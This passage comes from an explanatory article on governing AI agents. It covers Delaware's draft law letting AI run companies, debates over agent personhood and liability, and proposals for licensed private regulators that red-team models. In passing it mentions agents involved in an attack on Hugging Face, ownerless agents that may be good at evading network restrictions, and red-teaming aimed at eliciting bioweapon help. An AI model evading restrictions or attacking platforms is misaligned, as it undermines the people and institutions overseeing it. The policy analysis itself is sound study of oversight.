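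As of 19 November 2026, the bill was a draft that had not been introduced, according to *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026). Spotlight Delaware expects it to be introduced in 2027. To pass, it would need the votes of three-fifths of the members of each chamber. The outlet names John Mark Zeberkiewicz, a corporate lawyer at Richards Layton and Finger, as the principal drafter. He told Spotlight Delaware that the liability shield is companies' incentive to take part. The state also has an incentive, because company taxes and fees provide about a third of its revenue.

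Norm Ai leads a public-private partnership that is developing the framework for industry's involvement. Its chief executive, John Nay, and Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, made the case for the bill in Fortune. In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (2026), they argue that a legal identity makes an agent's conduct traceable and gives claimants a defendant. They expect autonomous businesses without a lawful home in the United States to move offshore, beyond the reach of any court. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* objects that the official who would run the programme and the founder of a company building it presented the plan together.

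James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor on 26 October 2026 to request documents on safety assessments and industry involvement. Comer warned that the inquiry could lead to federal legislation restricting state AI initiatives, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). The law professor Andrew Baker told the Financial Times that the liability shield looked too generous and that its supporters had not justified it well enough. The governor's office said it was reviewing the letter.

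### The case against personhood

Deborah DeMott, sole Reporter for the American Law Institute's 2006 restatement of agency law, argues that an AI agent is not an agent in the legal sense. Mik (2026) reviews DeMott's article, "When Agentic AI Met the Common Law of Agency", in *A Warning on Agentic AI*. A legal agent is a person who agrees to act for someone else, remains under their control and owes them loyalty. The agent can also be liable for losses, so it needs assets. AI agents are not persons and cannot enter that relationship. DeMott describes such a system as "an instrumentality created by its developer and deployed by its user", and on this view its autonomy makes no legal difference.

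DeMott would still borrow the rule of apparent authority from agency law. If a business presents an AI agent as able to make deals, it could have to honour any deal that the other party reasonably believed the business had authorised. That would help the lamp supplier if the user had privately told the agent to spend no more than $20,000. Mik thinks the rule may be unnecessary, because the user of a tool is responsible for it anyway. She also doubts that customers see a company and its software as separate parties. In *Moffatt v Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal treated the airline's chatbot as part of its website.

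Agency law can also treat people as knowing whatever their agents know. DeMott suggests that applying this to AI could simplify litigation, but a user might then be deemed to know all the information in the system. Mik urges caution because knowledge in a neural network's weights is hard to extract. Under Delaware's draft, an AIC would similarly be presumed to know any fact that its agent "can derive" from its training, which would cover an enormous number of facts for a model trained on much of the internet.

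Hadfield is asking whether legislatures will need to change current law, so DeMott's account of that law does not refute her. If the agent is treated as a tool and its user is identifiable and can pay, the victim can sue the user without any new kind of legal entity. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, also attribute an AI system's conduct to identifiable human principals. Nay is also the chief executive of Norm Ai, but his positions are compatible because the legal person in an AIC is the company, not the software. A paper described on Oxford Law Blogs (2026) would instead place safety duties directly on the companies that use AI. The paper argues that the gaps in existing law are probably narrow enough for targeted reform.

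Treating AI agents as tools makes it hard to hold users liable for them in the way employers are liable for employees. LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out that this kind of liability requires the employee to have committed a wrong. To apply it to users, a court would have to find that the AI agent breached a duty. LawAI therefore favours giving agents legal duties of their own, which need not come with property or rights.

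Other opponents fear that personhood would let people escape responsibility. Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists on 30 October 2026 that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility, according to Catholic World News. Marginal Revolution's *Capitalizing untethered AI agents* (2026) reports that a few US states have introduced bills to bar AI personhood, and that President Javier Milei of Argentina has proposed letting AI agents own and manage corporations. The historian Yuval Noah Harari responded to Milei's proposal by asking what the law could do to an entity with no money to lose and no body to imprison.

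Capital requirements address compensation but not punishment. Shruti Rajagopalan argues that nonhuman legal persons, from Roman associations to Hindu idols and rivers, have always acted through human officeholders who could be questioned, prosecuted and replaced under the law. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes her conclusion that personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient for governing AI agents. Delaware's draft keeps a human contact, the "member representative", but does not make that person answerable for what the agent does. Hadfield's comparison with companies is weakest on punishment, because an AI manager, unlike a company's directors, cannot be imprisoned.

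### Agents with no traceable owner

None of these alternatives to personhood helps a victim who cannot find anyone behind the agent. Seán Boddy of Harvard Law School and colleagues address that case in an article summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Boddy et al. on a Charter of the AI Forest* (2026). They compare AI agents to dogs and wolves, which medieval English forest law treated according to how dangerous they were and whether they had an owner. Agents with owners would carry a "digital collar" identifying the responsible person. Agents without an owner could incorporate, and would need assets or insurance before using the open network. The article cites the attack on Hugging Face as a warning, although OpenAI turned out to be responsible for the agents involved.

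Boddy and colleagues expect some ownerless agents to incorporate voluntarily, because they would otherwise lose access to the network. That depends on networks enforcing the restrictions against software that may be good at evading them. Someone would also have to supply the capital. An agent that had earned money might pledge its own, but an insurer would have to decide whether to cover a customer with no owner and perhaps no history. An ownerless agent could not use Delaware's AIC, because the draft dissolves any AIC that has no member.

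## Can licensed private companies regulate AI?

Registers would show a government which models and agents are in use, and liability rules would determine who pays for harm, but someone still has to work out what a developer must do to make a model acceptably safe. Hadfield's third proposal, the "regulatory market", would give much of this work to licensed private companies. The government would decide what result it wants, and these companies, which Hadfield calls regulatory service providers (RSPs), would compete to find ways of achieving it. Every AI developer would have to hire an RSP and follow its rules.

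### How the idea developed

Hadfield introduced the model in chapter 10 of her book *Rules for a Flat World*. Clark and Hadfield applied it to AI in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). Their worked example was a market for protecting commercial drones against "adversarial attacks", tiny changes to an image that make an AI system misread it. They also looked for lessons in four industries where private bodies already did some of the regulating.

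*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026), which began as a 2023 preprint, rebuilt the case around two faults in current AI governance, which it calls the technical and democratic deficits. It used frontier models and bioweapons as examples instead of drones, and considered how China might fit in. The PNAS paper condensed this argument, introduced the name RSP and presented the idea alongside the two registers. It also added a detailed comparison with an existing private regulator in finance and a longer reply to the worry that companies would capture their regulators.

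Hadfield and her co-author Jack Clark both have ties to organisations with a stake in the proposal. Clark worked at OpenAI in 2020, when Hadfield also listed it among her affiliations. He has since co-founded Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and would have to hire a licensed private regulator under the proposal. Since 2025, Hadfield has advised Fathom, a non-profit that promotes a version of the approach to legislatures.

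### The technical and democratic deficits

The technical deficit is that nobody yet knows how to turn "safe AI" into detailed rules. Other products have such rules. In Canada, a doll fails its safety test if the fabric, held at a 45-degree angle, catches fire within one second and the flame travels 127 millimetres in seven seconds or less. No comparable test exists for whether an AI system is "fair" or "robust". Fairness alone can be measured in several statistical ways, and no system can satisfy all of them.

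Governments have therefore left the details to developers and to private standards bodies, whose technical committees consist mostly of industry employees. This worked for steam boilers, whose safety standards the private Franklin Institute developed in 1836, because everyone agreed that boilers should not explode. But people disagree about how much risk of discrimination or disaster is worth accepting for the benefits of AI. The democratic deficit is that private bodies are making this choice, which Hadfield and Clark think politically accountable governments should make.

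The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 requires a business to adopt a responsible AI policy and assess its effects, but it has two faults. It lets the business choose its own objectives, and it leaves the business to work out the technical details. Such standards also cost money to read, and Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for fourteen of them.

China has dealt with the technical deficit through command-and-control regulation, in which the government specifies what companies must do. Under a 2024 standard for generative AI, developers keep one bank of at least 500 questions that a model should refuse and another of at least 500 that it should answer. To pass, the model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse and at most 5 percent of those it should answer.

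Such a rule is clear, and the state has made the political choice itself. But passing the test proves little about dangers outside the question banks, and officials have to revise the test as models change. Hadfield and Clark add that the rule's effect on the quality and cost of AI systems is unknown.

### How a regulatory market would work

Hadfield and Clark's main example concerns the risk that someone uses a frontier model to make a biological weapon. The process would have five steps:

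1. The government sets an outcome. In the PNAS version, a model must not raise the risk of a non-state actor developing a bioweapon above the risk from existing non-AI tools.
2. A panel of experts licenses several RSPs. Each applicant must show that its methods justify high confidence in the models it approves, and the panel decides what "high confidence" means.
3. By a fixed date, every frontier developer must hire a licensed RSP.
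4. The RSP writes the technical requirements and tests the model by "red-teaming", which means trying to make it give dangerous help. The government can authorise the RSP to fine customers that break its rules.
5. The government audits the RSPs and can suspend or revoke their licences. A developer in good standing with its RSP is in good standing with the government.

Developers already hire outside testers such as METR and Apollo Research, which were both non-profits when Hadfield and Clark wrote their proposal. The proposal would require developers to hire a tester and would make testers answerable to the government for the quality of their work.

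Hadfield compares the arrangement with the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private membership body that regulates American securities dealers. FINRA writes rules for its members and can fine, suspend or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, must approve the rules and oversees how FINRA enforces them. FINRA shows that a private body can hold regulatory power under public supervision. But it has no competitors, and the SEC approves its rules instead of judging it by outcomes. Some scholars think it has come to behave like a government agency.

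Competition is supposed to give investors a reason to fund better testing methods, because an RSP that found a cheaper or less disruptive way to meet the government's target would win customers. It is also supposed to make revoking a licence more realistic, because customers can move to another RSP. RSPs are not supposed to compete on safety, since all of them must meet the same target.

RSPs could also work across borders. Hadfield and Clark imagine seven RSPs that check facial recognition systems for bias, some by auditing the training data, others by using statistical tests or a human jury. Each country would license the RSPs whose methods it trusted. A developer regulated by one RSP could then sell in several countries without those countries having to agree on a common standard.

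### When would leniency pay?

An RSP earns its income from the companies it regulates, so it may be tempted to go easy on them. As a hypothetical example, suppose an RSP can earn an extra $6 million this year by being lax, and its licence is worth $50 million in future profits. Being lax is profitable if the chance of losing the licence is below 12 percent, because 12 percent of $50 million is $6 million.

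For common harms, a government could probably make the risk that high. If several RSPs each oversaw thousands of self-driving cars, officials could compare the cars' accident rates and investigate the RSPs with the highest rates.

Bioweapons attacks are much harder to use as a measure of an RSP's work. Suppose lax testing raises the yearly chance of an AI-assisted attack from 0.1 percent to 0.5 percent. If the government revoked licences only after an attack, the lax RSP's expected loss would be $250,000, far less than the $6 million it gained. A year without an attack would be almost no evidence of good work, because careful and lax RSPs would both nearly always have clean records.

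The government would therefore have to catch poor testing before it led to harm. It might give each RSP a model with a hidden dangerous ability and see whether the RSP found it. If each test exposed a lax RSP 60 percent of the time, officials would need to test every RSP, without warning, more often than once every five years on average. That is not many tests, but the government would need people who could design convincing ones.

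Hadfield argues that governments can judge whether a method achieves its goal even if they could not have invented it. This argument is persuasive for car accidents, but for rare catastrophes the expert panel would mostly have to judge the methods themselves, which requires some of the knowledge that governments lack. Hadfield and Clark accept that overseeing RSPs would take more technical staff than governments have now.

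### Objections and precedents

Credit rating agencies are the best-known example of private regulators that became too lenient. American regulators began relying on their ratings in the 1930s, for example to decide which bonds banks could buy. In the 1970s the agencies began charging the companies that issued the bonds instead of the investors who bought them. They rated Enron highly until it went bankrupt, and in 2008 they downgraded whole classes of mortgage securities from the top grade to junk almost overnight. Competition did not reliably prevent this leniency. Clark and Hadfield cite research finding that Standard & Poor's responded to reputational damage by issuing more optimistic ratings than its rivals.

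They blame the credit rating agencies' failures on a lack of oversight. The SEC shielded the agencies from lawsuits over inaccurate ratings, and a 2006 law barred it from regulating their methods. So many other rules relied on the ratings that the threat of withdrawing an agency's approval was hardly credible. A regulatory market would by design avoid the legal shield and the ban on regulating methods, but withdrawing a license could again become an empty threat if a few private regulators became indispensable.

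A government may also be too weak to supervise private regulators well. Before two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, the US aviation authority had let Boeing's own employees do much of the safety certification. Government investigators had already found that one inspector, who oversaw nearly 400 people doing such work at manufacturers, reviewed the work of only nine in 2014. Clark and Hadfield reply that an independent private regulator would not have the same conflict of interest as Boeing's staff, and that its fees would cover part of the cost of regulation. They concede that the government's share would still depend on politics.

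Hadfield points out that public regulators are also vulnerable to capture, through campaign donations, jobs in industry and reliance on companies for information. An RSP wants to please its customers, but it would lose all of them if it lost its licence, and its rivals would have a reason to report it for cheating. She concludes that capture is probably no more likely with RSPs than with public regulators, and may be less likely. The illustration above suggests that this depends on the harm, because the threat of losing a licence is weak where officials cannot see failures.

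The most serious obstacle for frontier AI may be that only a handful of companies build frontier models. Hadfield and Clark imagine a government overseeing five or ten regulatory service providers (RSPs) instead of 1,000 AI companies. If four RSPs split eight frontier developers equally, each would have two customers and could lose half its income by finding one of them noncompliant. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that a market with two or three regulated companies could not support much competition. An international market would add customers, though probably not many at the frontier. The model looks more practical for the thousands of businesses that use AI in hiring, lending or medicine.

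Private regulators may not compete even if they have enough customers. A 2007 law created a similar system for lawyers in England and Wales, where a public board oversees several approved regulators. Newer kinds of legal business quickly won about a third of the market, but the regulators hardly changed their methods. Each regulated a particular profession, so a lawyer who wanted to switch regulators would have had to retrain.

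Medical devices are a more encouraging case. Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States accept a single audit of a manufacturer by an approved private auditor. Between January 2017 and August 2018, the number of participating manufacturers rose from 222 to 2,711. This shows that companies will use an international market for audits, but it provides little evidence about safety. The auditors apply standards that governments have chosen, whereas RSPs would devise their own requirements.

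### A model of the incentives

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, used evolutionary game theory to study how a government should pay private regulators. Their simulated market has 50 regulators and 50 AI companies, which tend to copy their highest-earning peers. A regulator can invest in good testing, which catches an unsafe company 60 percent of the time, or save the money and catch none. Companies race to market and can gain speed by skipping safety work. They see how good their regulator is before deciding whether to skip it.

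The study compares two ways of paying regulators. A regulator earns a "bounty" only when it catches an unsafe company. A "vigilant" payment goes to every regulator, but the government takes it back from those that miss an unsafe company. In the main example, good testing costs the regulator 1 unit and the payment is 1.2 units. The table shows a regulator's profit, assuming companies behave safely only if they face good testing.

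| Payment | Regulator invests in good testing | Regulator does not invest |
|---|---|---|
| Bounty | −1 | 0 |
| Vigilant | +0.2 | 0 |

If regulators earn a bounty for catching unsafe companies, a good regulator deters unsafe behaviour and then has nobody left to catch. It stops investing in good testing, and the companies become unsafe again. Vigilant payments reward deterrence, so many regulators, though not all, keep investing. In the simple case, the payment only has to exceed the extra cost of good testing.

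Bova and colleagues also compared the market with a government regulator that was equally good at catching unsafe companies. The government regulator deterred all unsafe behaviour when society would prefer companies to be safe, but it also slowed companies down when the risks were low enough that society would prefer speed. The market did this less, because private regulators stopped investing when they could not change what companies did. The better system therefore depends on how dangerous AI is. When the model included large harms to outsiders, over-regulation mattered much less, which weakens the market's main advantage over the government.

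The results support Hadfield's view that oversight is essential, but they do not show that a government could provide it. Vigilant payments work only if officials can discover what a regulator missed, and the model assumes they can. It also assigns companies to regulators, so it does not directly test whether companies would shop around for a lenient one.

### Attempts to make it law

California came closest to trying the idea with Senate Bill 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025. The state's attorney general would have approved private bodies called "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI models and applications. Senator McNerney's office described their standards as voluntary. In return for certification, a developer would have had a defence against lawsuits for personal injury or property damage, except in cases of intentional misconduct.

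The California Senate Judiciary Committee's bill analysis, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), warned that immunity would weaken developers' incentive to take care and leave injured people to bear their own losses. It also noted that certifiers would audit their own independence and that the attorney general could not amend their plans. Fathom sponsored the bill and named itself as one of the few organisations qualified to be a certifier. In *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, Fathom describes itself as a non-profit that is funded by philanthropists and takes no corporate donations. Opponents of the bill included the California Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Attorneys of California.

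Legislators gradually removed the legal protection. By May 2025, certification would only have created a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). The governor signed a much weaker version on 9 September 2026. It gives a state agency until January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations" (IVOs), according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). No developer has to hire an IVO, and courts may consider an audit but need not treat it as conclusive. A companion law creates a state register of AI auditors, CIO Dive reports. The software trade group BSA had objected that the bill could make California diverge from international standards.

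Other legislatures have taken up different parts of the idea. Illinois passed the first state AI law in the US to require independent audits, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). In July, the law firm DLA Piper (2026) described a draft "Great American AI Act", circulated by two members of Congress, that would have the federal government license IVOs. Virginia has only ordered a study, which Fathom (2026) welcomed. Fathom also reports that Connecticut's legislature passed a bill with a voluntary pilot.

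| Measure | Must developers hire a private body? | What the private body does |
|---|---|---|
| Hadfield's model | Yes | Writes and enforces requirements to meet a government outcome |
| SB 813 as introduced | No | Certifies developers under its own plan, which gives them a defence in court |
| SB 813 as enacted | No | Assesses risks; courts may consider its audits |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Yes, large developers | Audits compliance with the state's AI safety law |
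| Great American AI Act (draft) | Yes, large frontier developers | Audits developers under a federal licence |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | No | Checks products against state safety standards |

Most of these schemes are voluntary, which is their biggest departure from Hadfield's model. A careless developer can stay out, and one that loses an IVO's approval keeps its right to do business. Illinois requires developers to hire a private body, but developers still write the safety plans that they must publish, so much of the democratic deficit remains. In Connecticut the state would set the standards, but nobody would have to use an IVO to meet them. The federal draft would require developers to hire licensed private bodies, but these would be auditors and would not necessarily write the technical rules.

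A voluntary scheme might still be a first step. Clark and Hadfield suggested in 2020 that an industry consortium could authorise private regulators until a public agency was ready to take over. These regulators would gain experience, but the developers most willing to join would probably be those that least need regulation.

### What lawmakers would still have to design

Setting licensing criteria is the hardest part, especially for harms that have never happened. California's agency must consider an IVO's staff, methods and independence, which are easier to check than whether its approval means a model is safe. To adopt Hadfield's version, a legislature would also have to state how much risk it accepts, which SB 813 does not specify.

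Developers have to be able to switch RSPs easily enough for RSPs to compete, but they should not be able to escape a bad result by switching. Clark and Hadfield suggest requiring the old RSP to give its test sets and results to the new one. Lawmakers would also need to decide how long a developer could keep operating after its RSP lost its licence.

Conflict-of-interest rules would have to cover shareholdings and future employment as well as fees. SB 813 lets IVOs charge market rates but bans payments that depend on the result. Hadfield and Clark hope that engineers will leave AI companies to found RSPs, because those engineers know the technology best. Some of them would presumably own shares in their former employers or hope to work for them again.

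Hadfield and Clark consider capping each RSP's market share to prevent a monopoly. That could work for RSPs that regulate hiring software, but a cap might leave those that regulate frontier models with too few customers to pay for their research. A government could subsidise those RSPs or test the models itself.
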